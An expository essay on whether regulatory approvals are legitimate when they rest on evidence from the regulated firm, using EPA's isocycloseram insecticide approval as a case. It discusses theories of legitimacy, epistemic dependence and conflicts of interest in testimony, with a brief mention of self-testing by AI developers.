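# Legitimacy of regulatory decisions that rest on evidence from the regulated party

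## What regulators take from the firms they regulate

Governments forbid the sale of pesticides, medicines, aircraft and many other products until a public regulator has approved them. The company seeking approval, rather than the regulator, usually runs the tests or pays a laboratory to run them. It then sends in the results, usually with its own interpretation. In some industries it also lends the regulator staff. This arrangement is normal in much of the world, but it raises an old worry that a decision made in the public's name may rest on the word of the company it is supposed to control. The worry is about legitimacy, which is a decision's standing as a rightful exercise of public power, whether or not the decision is correct.

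### The file on one insecticide

In June 2021 Syngenta Crop Protection, a maker of farm chemicals, asked the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a new insecticide, isocycloseram. Pesticides must be registered before they can be sold. EPA signed the approval in November 2025. The memorandum giving its reasons is an exhibit to *Petition for Review* (2026), in which the Center for Biological Diversity and Center for Food Safety ask a federal appeals court to set the approval aside.

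The file starts with experiments supplied by the company. Moore, McCarroll-Butler and colleagues (2021), in *How Protective to the Environment is the Pesticide Risk Assessment*, put the usual number at 100 or more studies per pesticide (four of the six authors worked for Syngenta). The studies behind Health Canada's proposed decision on isocycloseram, *Isocycloseram, A21377 CP, A21708 CP, A22466 CP, EQUENTO RFC and A23294 TO* (2026), include feeding trials on quail and mallards, tests on water fleas and crayfish, and honeybee trials in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

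EPA's scientists take over once the results are in. One rat study fixed the amount of isocycloseram that EPA considers a person can safely eat every day over the long term. Rats that received 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day showed no harm. At 7 milligrams the males had smaller testes, less sperm and liver changes. EPA took the harmless dose, divided it by ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, and divided by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others:

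$$\frac{2}{10 \times 10} = 0.02 \text{ mg per kg per day}$$

American law adds a third factor of ten to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. EPA set this factor at 1, reasoning that young animals in the studies had shown no special sensitivity, although the main rat and rabbit studies of fetal development had stopped short of the standard maximum dose. EPA estimated that children aged one and two, the most exposed group, would take in 67% of the limit. If the extra factor had stayed at ten, the same intake would have been nearly seven times the limit. The intake estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that growers treat all of every permitted crop and that residues on crops are at the legal maximum. EPA therefore relied on the company's rat data for the figure of 2 and on its own judgement for every step after that.

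EPA found from the company's own studies, which it calls "registrant-submitted", that the product posed risks above the agency's levels of concern for bees and small water animals. Its model estimated the long-term exposure of adult honeybees at up to 1,537 times the dose that had caused no harm in the laboratory. With residues measured in the field, the figure fell to 56. EPA still approved the product. The pesticide statute requires it to weigh risks against benefits, and it gave much weight to having a new way to kill insects that have grown resistant to older chemicals. It assessed the benefits using both Syngenta's field trials and independently published ones. It also put restrictions on the label, including a ban on spraying orchards in bloom.

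Syngenta also supplied the judgement when EPA wanted to know whether isocycloseram is more potent in mixtures with other chemicals than their separate effects would suggest. Companies sometimes claim such effects in patents, so Syngenta searched the American patents, found seven that might be relevant, applied EPA's five criteria and reported that none met them all. EPA staff reviewed the submission and agreed, "based on the information provided by Syngenta".

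The public became involved late, when EPA published a proposed decision in May 2025. EPA received 275 comments and answered them in a separate document. When it announced the result, EPA (2025) said it had identified no human health risks of concern when people use the products as the labels direct.

### Data, evaluations and staff

Companies supply regulators with data, evaluations and expert staff. Data are test results, such as how much rats weighed or how many bees died. Evaluations interpret those results, for example by concluding that a weight loss is too small to count as harm, or that a patent is irrelevant. Expert staff are company employees who assess or draft on the regulator's behalf, as when an aircraft maker's engineers check a design for the aviation authority. The regulator then receives a finished judgement made in its name.

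Readers of a long technical document can easily lose track of which parts are data and which are evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to prevent this in its reviews of cancer medicines with a form called the *Assessment Aid*. The form divides parts of the review document into sections for the data, "The Applicant's Position" and the agency's assessment. The company writes the first two, within a limit of 100 pages for a new medicine, and generally can't revise them after submission. FDA's reviewers then add their assessment to the same document. The form is voluntary, and FDA's *2025 OCE Annual Report* describes it as part of the agency's current process.

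Readers of the finished document can see whose view is whose, which most regulatory files don't allow. The drawback is that the reviewers start from the company's selection of what matters. FDA expects them to make up for this, and argues that spending less time on formatting leaves more for analyses "that may have been omitted by the applicant". That depends on whether reviewers under time pressure look for what is missing, which a form can't guarantee.

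### Approvals and rules

Everything so far concerns an approval, which is a decision, requested by one company, about particular products. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking some further step, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. The regulator has power over the testing because it can veto that step.

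A general rule, by contrast, binds everybody in a class, and EPA made one from the same Syngenta file. EPA's *Isocycloseram; Pesticide Tolerances* (2025), which the same official signed on the same day as the approval, sets the maximum residue of the chemical in foods such as almonds and goat fat. The rule also has a different legal test, under which EPA must find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" without counting the chemical's benefits to farmers.

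Syngenta proposed the residue limits for the rule, and EPA changed a fair number of them. It cut the limit for citrus oil from 190 parts per million to 80, to match the international standard, and raised the limit for leafy vegetables from 9 to 10. It rejected a single limit for all tree nuts because almonds carried twenty times as much residue as pecans.

Unlike most rules, residue limits are requested by companies. A drinking-water standard for an industrial pollutant usually starts with the regulator, and no firm is waiting for permission. This difference affects what evidence is available. Wagner (2003), in *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, points out that research into the harms of a firm's own product is as likely to bring more regulation as less, so the firm has little reason to pay for it. Missing studies keep a company off the market when it needs approval, but may benefit it when a regulator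 has to justify a new restriction.

Wagner also shows why the evaluation matters so much in both settings. Setting a safe level means alternating between questions that experiments can answer and questions that they can't. An experiment can find the dose at which half the mice develop tumours, but it can't settle whether benign tumours should count, which method to use to extrapolate from high doses to low ones or from mice to people, or how many cancers in a million a society will tolerate. Wagner argues that agencies can hide contested policy choices inside technical reasoning. A company that interprets its own results can presumably do the same, and in that case the choices aren't even made by a public body.

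### Independent evidence and independent evaluation

A regulator can have independent evidence without independent evaluation, or the reverse, but people often say "independent" without specifying which they mean. Here, independent evidence is evidence that someone other than the regulated party produced and that the regulated party does not control. Independent evaluation is an assessment of evidence by someone other than the regulated party, whoever produced the evidence.

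EPA and Health Canada evaluated isocycloseram independently, but with very little independent evidence. Syngenta sent both agencies the same application, and they exchanged work and met to compare notes, but they still reached different conclusions. EPA found nothing in the studies that called for a limit on how much a person may eat in a single day. Health Canada did set such a limit, and calculated that women and girls aged 13 to 49 could take in 115% of it, mostly because of head lettuce. It therefore refused to support use on head lettuce and proposed a residue limit of 0.01 parts per million for that crop. EPA's limit for leafy vegetables, which include head lettuce, is a thousand times higher. EPA also saw no sign that the young were more sensitive than adults, while Health Canada saw "an indication" that they were.

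Both agencies worked mainly from Syngenta's tests. Their disagreement is some evidence that regulators do not simply copy what companies tell them. But a second agency can evaluate only what is in the file. If the studies themselves had been flawed, or if a revealing study had never reached the regulators, both agencies could well have missed the problem.

Companies also assess evidence that is independent of them. In the European Union, a company applying for approval of a pesticide has to search the published academic literature and rate the reliability of what it finds. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, checked nine approval files and counted about 434 published studies that reported serious harm. The applicants had found 99 of them and rated none as reliable. The national authority responsible for the first review agreed each time, and by PAN Europe's account nobody overturned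 the assessments.

This count is a campaign group's own, and it doesn't show that the ratings were wrong. Officially, the system is neutral. Borg (2014), in *Answer given by Mr Borg on behalf of the Commission*, told the European Parliament that it "does not distinguish a priori" between studies an applicant financed and other studies. Many academic papers leave out details that a regulator needs. EPA makes the same complaint about the published literature, and when it can't explain why a published study conflicts with a company's study, it may ask the company for more data. PAN Europe replies that three employees of BASF, a chemical company, created the scale applicants used to rate reliability, and that the scale ranks industry's standardised studies highest. Either a biased scale or poor reporting by academics could explain a result of none out of 99. Finding out which would take an independent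 evaluation, in which someone with no stake in the answer reread the 99 papers.

### Burden of proof, and why the firm does the testing

A burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is insufficient. For pesticides in the United States, that is the applicant, which must show that its product meets the legal standard and gets no registration if its studies are inadequate. Relying on the company's evidence therefore does not mean presuming that the product is safe, and if anything the law presumes the opposite until the company has made its case.

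Who bears the burden of proof is a separate question from who runs the tests. A government could run every test itself and still refuse approval whenever the results were unclear, or it could leave all the testing to companies and still have to prove harm before refusing. How heavy the burden is also depends on what the regulator will accept. The children's safety factor places a smaller burden of proof within the larger one, because the tenfold margin stands unless reliable data justify a different one. EPA held that the data on isocycloseram did, and it also waived two types of study, on the immune system and the developing nervous system.

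One reason not to have the state do the testing is that, before approval, the company may be the only party that has the product in any quantity or knows how to make it. Isocycloseram was new to the American market, and outside scientists usually don't study a chemical much until people are using it.

Cost is the other obvious reason regulators rely on companies' tests. Testing is expensive, and EPA's *Cost Estimates of Studies Required for Pesticide Registration* lists prices that the agency uses to judge whether a minor use of a pesticide would repay a company's costs. *Pressure mounts on European Food Safety Authority*, published by the campaign site GMWatch, reported that Bernhard Url, then the authority's director, put the cost of public testing at hundreds of millions of euros. He said a single American study of the plastics ingredient bisphenol A had cost taxpayers €30 million. It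 seems fair that whoever stands to profit should pay, and the European Union's Court of Justice has defended company testing on similar grounds.

Carpenter and Ezell note that a regulator's veto also gives companies an incentive to test more than they otherwise would, because regulators usually want more proof than a company would want for itself. A company with other products on the way has a further reason to behave well, since it will deal with the same agency again.

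These are good reasons for making the company pay, but weaker reasons for letting it choose the laboratory, design the study and write up the results, since a regulator could collect a fee and commission the tests itself. The usual answer is that safeguards make this unnecessary. EPA prescribes how companies must run the standard tests, audits laboratories, and requires the raw data so that its staff can check the results. Such measures make it hard to invent a result or run an experiment carelessly without anyone noticing. They do less about the choice of what to study, and the right to recheck raw data helps only to the extent that staff have time to use it.

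When a public body allows or forbids something based mainly on what the company concerned has told it, what has to be true for the rest of us to accept the decision as properly ours?

Whether regulators can legitimately rely on a firm's own evidence is now a pressing question for artificial intelligence, because developers run most of the tests on their own models and governments have begun to base laws and release decisions on the results. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the approach used for drug approval will transfer easily to AI, because the regulated product is hard to define and there is no settled list of harms to test for.

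## What makes a regulatory decision legitimate

People call a regulatory decision legitimate either because the public accepts it or because the regulator had the right to make it and made it properly. A decision can easily meet one of these standards but not the other when a company supplies the evidence, because few outsiders know how the regulator reached it.

### Acceptance and rightful authority

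The German sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), a regime is legitimate in Weber's sense if the people under it believe in its authority, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. The belief doesn't have to be justified. Weber wanted to explain why some political orders are stable, and thought that faith in an order kept behaviour steadier than self-interest or habit could. The political scientist Scharpf (2009) similarly argues that people who think an authority is legitimate tend to comply even with rules they dislike, so the government needs fewer controls and penalties.

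Public acceptance is not enough to make a regulatory decision legitimate, because it can rest on ignorance. Suppose a regulator approves a product without opening the file, and nobody hears about it. The public trusts the approval as much as if staff had spent a year on the studies. When a newspaper breaks the story, people lose that trust and object to a defect the approval had all along. Regulators still need acceptance, because shoppers who distrust a food agency will ignore its reassurances even when the agency is right.

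Most political philosophers use "legitimacy" to mean the rightful exercise of power, which can still lead to mistakes. The American philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. Similarly, an agency that carefully approves a medicine later found to damage the heart has made a mistake, but it hasn't overstepped its authority.

Many of these philosophers wanted to know what justifies a state in coercing people. An approval doesn't obviously coerce anyone, but it does change people's position. Before EPA approved isocycloseram, American growers could not legally spray it on lettuce. Now they can, and people who had no say may be eating traces of it. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum's view suits such cases well, because he treats legitimate authority as a power to change what other people are subject to, which need not include a right to their obedience.

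### Four accounts of rightful authority

The simplest account of legitimacy is legal authorisation. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature gives a regulator the power to approve pesticides, and an official of the regulator signs the approval. Everyone in the chain answers to someone else. This account explains why EPA may decide about isocycloseram and a university toxicology department may not, even if the department knows more. It explains much less about how EPA should decide, unless the statute spells that out.

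Other philosophers emphasize fair and open procedure. They argue that people will always disagree about which outcomes are good, so only a fair way of settling the disagreement can make the result binding on those who lose. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, replies that flipping a coin is also fair. A regulator that decided on every pesticide by coin toss would treat all applicants alike, but nobody would want it. One answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to also consider how thoroughly a procedure exposes claims to knowledge to criticism. By that standard, the 275 public comments on isocycloseram add some legitimacy, but how much depends on whether the commenters could see the studies and whether any comment could have changed the outcome.

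Another possible source of legitimacy is good results. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought a law legitimate if it contributed to people's happiness. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, had a subtler view, that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgement. This fits why most of us want regulators. A shopper has good reason to avoid poison but can't test a lettuce for it, so she does better by relying on the residue limit. The usual objection is that such theories give the people who lose out no reason to accept the decision, such as a beekeeper whose hives die for the sake of a larger total benefit. Approvals raise a further difficulty, because nobody has seen the results on the day of the decision, and the forecast of them comes largely from the applicant's file. Anyone who defends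 an approval by its expected results is therefore already relying largely on the company's evidence.

The fourth account requires reasons that citizens could accept. Rawls applied this test to constitutional essentials and basic justice, so using it on a residue limit stretches it. The political theorist Cristina Lafont gives a version that is easier to apply to regulation. She argues that a democracy owes each citizen a justification, and so can't require citizens to defer blindly, even to people who have found the correct answer. The beekeeper may never agree that new insecticides are worth the loss of some bees, but she may still accept how the agency reached that conclusion. The company's word that an insecticide is safe is not a reason anyone could expect her to accept, but it might become one if the agency can also explain how it would have found out if the company was wrong.

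Political scientists who study the European Union group much the same considerations by stage of policymaking. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well policies solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, objects that this leaves out what happens inside government between the two. She calls the missing part throughput legitimacy, and Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, gives five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

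For isocycloseram, the input is the pesticide statute and the elections behind it. The output is the decision's effect on pests, bees and people. The throughput is EPA's review, its published reasons and its replies to comments, and this is where the applicant's evidence comes in. Relying on that evidence does not change the statute's democratic basis. It may improve efficacy, since the agency gets its studies sooner and more cheaply. The risk is to accountability and transparency, and eventually to the output, because a regulator that a company has misled about a product will probably choose badly.

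### What the decision-maker has to know

Neither Scharpf's scheme nor Schmidt's settles how much a public body must know to decide legitimately. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, addresses that question with the example of an aircraft emergency in which a panicking flight attendant yells random instructions that happen to get everybody out efficiently. Peter argues that the attendant had no legitimate authority, only the appearance of authority, because he didn't know what he was doing.

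Prendergast (2023), in *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, quotes an example from Peter in which Parliament keeps the United Kingdom in the European Union through a series of haphazard votes. This happens to be the right thing to do, though nobody at the time can know it. Peter thinks being right does not make the decision legitimate, because legitimacy is supposed to settle what to do, and a fact that nobody can find out cannot settle that, so at least one citizen must have access to whatever makes the decision legitimate. Prendergast disputes other parts of Peter's theory but accepts this step.

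Knowledge isn't sufficient either. Estlund calls the belief that it is the "expert-boss fallacy", and he asks the expert, "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" Peter discusses a financial expert who knows exactly how you should save for retirement. You would be foolish to ignore her, but you are free to, because she has only given you advice. Expertise becomes authority only when an instruction triggers a reason that people already had. For example, drivers already have a reason to keep to the same side of the road as each other, so when a government picks a side, they have a reason to drive on that side. Syngenta presumably knows more about isocycloseram than anyone else, but this gives it no authority over what other people eat.

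Peter also thinks that expertise "tends to run out rather quickly" in politics, because the facts are uncertain and people reasonably disagree about values. When it does, legitimacy has to come from accountability. Two people in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and hold each other to the result without knowing which of them is right, and political institutions can work the same way. In Peter's view, a decision is illegitimate if the people making it ignore available expertise or claim expertise where there isn't any.

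Wagner pointed out that setting a safe level involves both questions that experiments can answer and questions that they can't. A company can properly tell a regulator what 2 milligrams a day does to a rat. If the regulator also takes the company's word on how much risk to honeybees is acceptable, it mistakes the company's preference for knowledge.

### The argument against relying on the regulated party

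These ideas allow a fairly precise statement of the worry about company evidence:

1. A regulatory decision is legitimate only if the public body reaches it by its own judgement, for reasons it can defend publicly.
2. A body that cannot check the decisive evidence adopts the supplier's judgement instead of using its own.
3. Regulators often cannot check what the regulated party supplies.
4. The supplier's interest in the outcome bars its judgement from standing in for the public's.

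If all four premises are true, many regulatory decisions are illegitimate, including lawful ones and correct ones. The premise about the supplier's interest is necessary because, without it, a regulator could reply that following an expert is a good way of using its own judgement, just as a sensible patient follows a doctor.

How often regulators are unable to check the evidence is an empirical question, and the answer varies by industry. How far a party's interest in the outcome undermines its testimony is also a difficult question. The other two premises are more philosophical, and each has serious opponents.

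### Is legal authority or a good result enough?

Someone who thinks legal authority is enough to make a decision legitimate will reject the first premise. On this view, the approval of isocycloseram is legitimate because EPA had the power to grant it, the right official signed it, and a court can set it aside if the agency broke the law.

One answer is that the law usually requires more. Before EPA could set residue limits for isocycloseram, it had to find a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and an agency can't find something without judging it. Courts in America and Europe have had to work out how much checking such duties involve. A regulator that signs without judging the evidence hasn't met the condition on which it holds its power. A legislature could remove the condition and let companies sell any pesticide they had certified as safe. That law might well be legitimate, since elected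 politicians would have chosen openly to trust companies and voters could punish them for it. But no regulator would be deciding anything under that law, so it would fall outside the first premise, which applies when the law promises the public an assessment.

The view that good results are enough to make a decision legitimate is harder to answer. *An instrumentalist theory of political legitimacy* (Brinkmann, 2024) argues that political power is justified mainly by its outcomes. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (Brinkmann, 2023) opens with a conscript whose country is fighting a war that is just, but for reasons that only top politicians and diplomats know. Brinkmann grants that forcing him to fight seems troubling, but concludes that legitimacy can depend on things people have no way of finding out.

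His first argument is that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, but ordinary people sometimes cannot recognise it, as was true of some members of slave-owning societies. Illegitimacy can therefore go undetected. He also replies to Peter that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise those in power as well as to settle what to do, and that this criticism would lose much of its point if it could never go beyond what a society can currently see.

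Brinkmann's case is good, but it weakens the first premise less than one might expect. A critic of regulators would agree that illegitimacy can go undetected, since an approval that rests on a doctored study looks fine to everybody. It would take a further argument to show that a decision can be legitimate when nobody had adequate grounds for it. Brinkmann also attacks a stronger demand than Peter needs, namely that any observer of average ability be able to know whether power is legitimate. Peter asks only that at least one citizen have access to the grounds, so a single toxicologist at the agency might be enough.

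### Two regulators

A thought experiment helps separate the result from the way a regulator reaches it. Two countries receive identical applications to approve an insecticide. In the first country, agency staff go through the raw data, recalculate the safe dose, notice that a group of rats is missing from one table and ask the company to explain. In the second, the head of the agency signs the approval on the day the file arrives. Both countries approve the product on the same conditions, and it turns out to be as safe as the company claimed. Both agencies acted under the same law, and the public in each country is content.

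Judged only by their results, the two approvals are equally legitimate. Peter would presumably compare the second regulator to the flight attendant, who also got things right without knowing what he was doing. But unlike him, the second regulator may not have been lucky. Perhaps companies usually submit honest files about good products. Suppose 90 of every 100 applications deserve approval. The second regulator gets 90 right by signing all of them. If the first regulator catches eight of the ten bad ones and never refuses a good one, it gets 98 right.

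A defender of the results view can use these numbers too. Brinkmann applies legitimacy mainly to organised ways of exercising power over time, and over time the regulator that checks does better. But the case for checking then depends entirely on how many bad applications there are. If companies became so reliable that checking never caught anything, a defender of that view would have to say that the first regulator's work was a waste of money and the second regulator's signature was just as good.

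Some readers will find that acceptable. The main objection is that the second regulator would have approved a bad file just as readily, so its decision wasn't a response to the evidence. Peter has since developed this idea into a book-length theory, in which legitimacy depends partly on how decisions respond to evidence about what there is most reason to do. The second regulator also can't tell a beekeeper why the product is on the market, except that the company applied. Even if it hired someone to write up excellent reasons afterwards, they wouldn't be why it approved the product.

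The first premise seems right, as long as "its own judgement" doesn't require the regulator to check all the evidence itself. Even the careful regulator didn't repeat the rat study. Its staff trusted that somebody in a laboratory had weighed the animals and written down the correct numbers.

### Everyone depends on someone

Epistemic dependence means relying on another person's knowledge because one cannot, or does not, check the matter oneself. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that this reliance is normally rational and that experts can't escape it any more than other people can. In his basic case, A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reason to believe that A has done the necessary work. Hardwig holds that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B couldn't follow A's evidence.

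His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived subatomic particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 relevant events. According to one of the physicists, many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. The authors were all experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the results had required it. If people who can't check the decisive evidence aren't using their own judgement, hardly anyone in modern science is.

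Hardwig accepts much of the second premise. He agrees that the dependent person takes over someone else's judgement, and says that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. But he denies that there is anything wrong with this. The critic of regulators therefore has to explain why dependence that is harmless among physicists should be harmful between a regulator and an applicant.

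Hardwig accepts that a layman can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. He adds that such suspicions matter more between a layman and an expert than among experts, where biased colleagues "will be found out" because others in the field can test their arguments. The physicist in his example expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years, but nobody is likely to produce a better version of a rat study of an insecticide that isn't yet on the market.

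An agency toxicologist can judge whether a company's statistics support its conclusion, and if she has the raw data she can redo the calculation. But she is no better placed than a layman to judge what happened in the laboratory, or whether the company ran another study that it never sent. A company's bias is therefore least dangerous where the agency has skilled staff and full data. With fewer skilled staff or less data, the agency has to rely more, as a layman would, on the word of a company that stands to gain.

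The contrast between a colleague and a party to the case is easy to exaggerate. Physicists have careers to protect, and Hardwig mentions the horror among scientists when one of them turns out to be a fraud. Companies have some reason to be honest with an agency they will deal with again. But a second difference would remain even if an applicant never lied or erred. If the regulator simply adopted its conclusions, the applicant would in effect have approved its own product, and Estlund's question about what makes it boss would still have no answer. The question doesn't come up among physicists, because no one in the team is ruling on another member's application.

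Hardwig also describes how B can avoid relying on A alone without doing everything personally. B can ask a third person, C, whether A is reliable, and then depends on C as well as A. A regulator does the same when it relies on a laboratory inspector or on another country's review. The second premise should therefore say that a regulator adopts the supplier's judgement if it cannot check the decisive evidence and has no good grounds for trusting that evidence apart from the supplier's own word. This version is hard to deny, but it counts against far fewer decisions.

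Most of the isocycloseram decision avoids this problem, because EPA could examine the company's data and drew its own conclusions from them. The patent search comes closest to an exception. EPA relied on what Syngenta had provided, although it could have searched the public patents itself. An agency that can check evidence but chooses not to is easier to blame than one that can't.

### Four questions to ask

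Since dependence comes in degrees, asking whether a regulator "relies on industry" won't get anyone very far. The arguments above point to more specific questions about any arrangement for supplying a regulator with evidence:

1. Who produced the evidence? A company's own study calls for more checking than a study by someone with nothing to gain.
2. Who else can check it? This includes the regulator's staff, but also other agencies and outside scientists, and it depends on whether they have the skill, the time and the underlying data.
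3. Who can see it and contest it? The people who bear the risk are owed reasons, and some of them may know things that neither the company nor the regulator does.
4. Can the regulator refuse? It needs the legal power to say no, and it also has to be able to use that power when a large company is waiting and the evidence is merely inconclusive.

A strong safeguard can partly make up for a weak one. Evidence from the applicant is much less worrying if several capable outsiders can review it, and keeping a trade secret from the public is more tolerable if an independent expert can examine it. But nothing makes up for a regulator's inability to refuse approval, because the regulator then can't act on any problems these checks reveal.

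## Believing a source that gains from being believed

Syngenta stood to gain from being believed when it told EPA that none of the seven patents met its criteria. Such a report is interested testimony. The argument against relying on regulated parties assumed that a company's judgement cannot stand in for the public's because the company has an interest in the outcome. Whether that is right depends partly on how much a speaker's stake reduces the credibility of their testimony.

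### Whether a speaker's word is enough

Philosophers disagree about what entitles people to believe what others tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, think a hearer needs positive reasons to regard the speaker as reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think a hearer has a right to believe the speaker unless the hearer has a "defeater", a reason to think that the report is false or the speaker unreliable. A defeater only counts if nothing else cancels it.

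A traveller in a foreign city is surely entitled to believe a passer-by's directions to her hotel, although she knows almost nothing about him, and reductionists struggle to explain why. Non-reductionists have trouble with the case of an anonymous blogger, whom a reader would be gullible to believe even though she may have no particular reason to doubt him. *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* (2024) defends non-reductionism by arguing that the debate has focused too much on avoiding falsehoods and too little on acquiring truths.

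The dispute between reductionists and non-reductionists matters less when the speaker has a stake. A reductionist regulator needs grounds for trusting this company about this product, such as earlier reports that proved accurate when checked. The company's assurance that its laboratory is careful isn't enough, because it is also testimony. A non-reductionist regulator is entitled to believe the company by default, but the company's interest defeats that entitlement, so the regulator needs something to restore it. An audit or a good record could satisfy either regulator. They would still disagree about a source with nothing to gain, such as a foreign university laboratory that the agency has never dealt with.

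In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero thinks philosophers have built their theories on the wrong examples. Much of what people hear comes from doctors, lawyers, manufacturers and politicians, who know more than their hearers and have different interests. Guerrero argues that in such settings hearers have no default right to believe what they are told. Even a true report from someone who knows the truth may not give the hearer knowledge, because the hearer could easily have been told something false and wouldn't have noticed.

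On this view, Syngenta could have known that its claim about the patents was true without EPA coming to know it from Syngenta's word. But how easily a company could have misled the agency depends on the claim. A false statement about patents, which are public, is much riskier than one about what happened in a closed laboratory.

### Let the hearer beware

*Caveat Auditor* (McBrayer, 2024) adapts "buyer beware" into a rule for hearers. Its example is a used-car salesman, who wants the highest price and is more likely to get it if you don't learn the car's true condition. On this view, as described in *Epistemic Autonomy, Trust, and Conflicts of Interest* (Brecka, 2024), you should trust a source more if its incentives fit your aim of finding the truth, less if they work against it, and a moderate amount if they do neither.

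McBrayer also ranks incentives above expertise. The salesman's expertise in cars makes matters worse, because experts are better equipped to deceive. Guerrero gives another reason for the same conclusion. A layman can't judge whether an expert's statement is even plausible and will find it hard to get confirmation from anyone who isn't an expert.

Both points apply less to an agency with its own toxicologists than to someone buying a car. The ranking also seems too strong for regulation, because even an honest source with no stake is useless to an agency if it knows nothing about the product. The agency needs to work out how much of an interested source's knowledge reaches it undistorted.

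A source can distort evidence without lying. Müller (2022), in *Epistemic Dependence, Cognitive Irrationality, and Epistemic Conflicts of Interests*, draws on psychological research showing that people, including well-educated ones, tend to form beliefs that are useful to them, for instance by recalling the evidence that suits them. A company toxicologist who decides that a change in the rats' livers is too small to matter may sincerely believe it, but might have decided otherwise at a university. Asking whether an applicant is honest is therefore less helpful to a regulator, because an honest applicant can still be biased.

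### When a conflict calls for distrust

Brecka agrees with McBrayer's main point but thinks it leaves several matters open, including how strong the rule is meant to be. Nearly everybody has some interest in being believed, if only for the sake of their reputation. If every such interest required hearers to lower their trust, they could hardly trust anyone. But if an interest is only one possible reason among many to lower trust, hearers can't tell from the rule what to do. Brecka wants an account of when a conflict of interest requires less trust.

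McBrayer holds that believing a source has a conflict of interest is enough to create a defeater. Brecka tests this with a case in which a man at a used-car lot tells you that a car has good brakes. In one version, he dresses and talks like a salesman but isn't one. In another, he is a salesman, and you ignore the obvious signs because you like to think well of people. Brecka thinks the conflict requires you to lower your trust only in the second version. If you distrust the man who only looks like a salesman, you make a mistake, though with a good excuse. Brecka proposes that a conflict requires lower trust if and only if the hearer is in a position to know about it.

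The applicant clearly meets this condition, since its name is on the application. The condition matters more for everyone else whose work ends up in the file. Suppose a professor writes to an agency in support of a product, and the agency never asks who paid for the research. If asking would have revealed that the applicant paid, the agency was arguably in a position to know, and its ignorance doesn't entitle it to treat the professor as disinterested.

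Brecka also worries that distrust can wrong an honest speaker. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that it is an insult not to be believed, and may be an injury. Telling someone "you only say that because they pay you" dismisses any reasons the person has given. Brecka therefore suggests that hearers should distrust a speaker because of a conflict of interest only when the hearers are in a position to know that it exists.

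A company scientist who has done careful work could fairly resent being treated as someone paid to say what the company wants. But a regulator can avoid most of the insult by asking every applicant for the same proof. Similarly, an auditor's request for receipts would be an accusation of theft only if the auditor asked some firms and not others.

General distrust would also do harm. In *In trust we trust*, Levy considers two betrayals in academic life: hoax papers sent to journals and a faked identity on social media. Levy argues that neither is a reason for people in such settings to become less trusting, because they depend on trust to learn anything. Regulators, like Hardwig's physicists, depend on other people's word, but they are better placed than journal editors to demand proof.

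### What an interest takes away

Brecka's condition specifies when a hearer should respond to a conflict of interest, but not how much. Brecka thinks that a conflict is usually what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which weakens the link between what a source reports and what is true without showing that the report is false. For example, if an inspector found that the scales used in Syngenta's study were broken, the study would no longer support its conclusion, but nobody would have learned anything new about the insecticide. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the conclusion itself, such as a second laboratory's finding of liver damage in rats at 2 milligrams a day, which would contradict Syngenta's study.

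People sometimes treat a source's incentive as evidence against its claim, not just as a reason to give the claim less weight. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) asked 77 American adults to imagine that someone had recommended a credit card to them, then told them that the person would receive nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if they signed up. Participants thought less of the card as the bonus rose, and they trusted partners and close friends more than strangers. When a stranger made the recommendation, ratings fell below the neutral midpoint, as though the advice were evidence that the card was bad. That inference may be rational, since a bank that pays $1,000 for each new customer may be selling something people wouldn't otherwise choose. But it goes beyond undercutting the recommendation, so it needs a separate justification.

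Some invented numbers show how undercutting works. Suppose that half of the products that reach a regulator are safe. A firm tests its own products and reports "pass" for 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a product is safe once the firm has reported a pass:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 0.61$$

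An independent tester also passes 95% of the safe products, but only 10% of the unsafe ones. A pass from this tester raises the chance of safety to about 90%. The same sums are easier to follow for 1,000 products, of which 500 are safe and 500 unsafe:

| Who reports | Safe products passed | Unsafe products passed | Chance that a passed product is safe | Chance that a failed product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
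| Firm | 475 | 300 | 61% | 89% |
| Independent tester | 475 | 50 | 90% | 95% |

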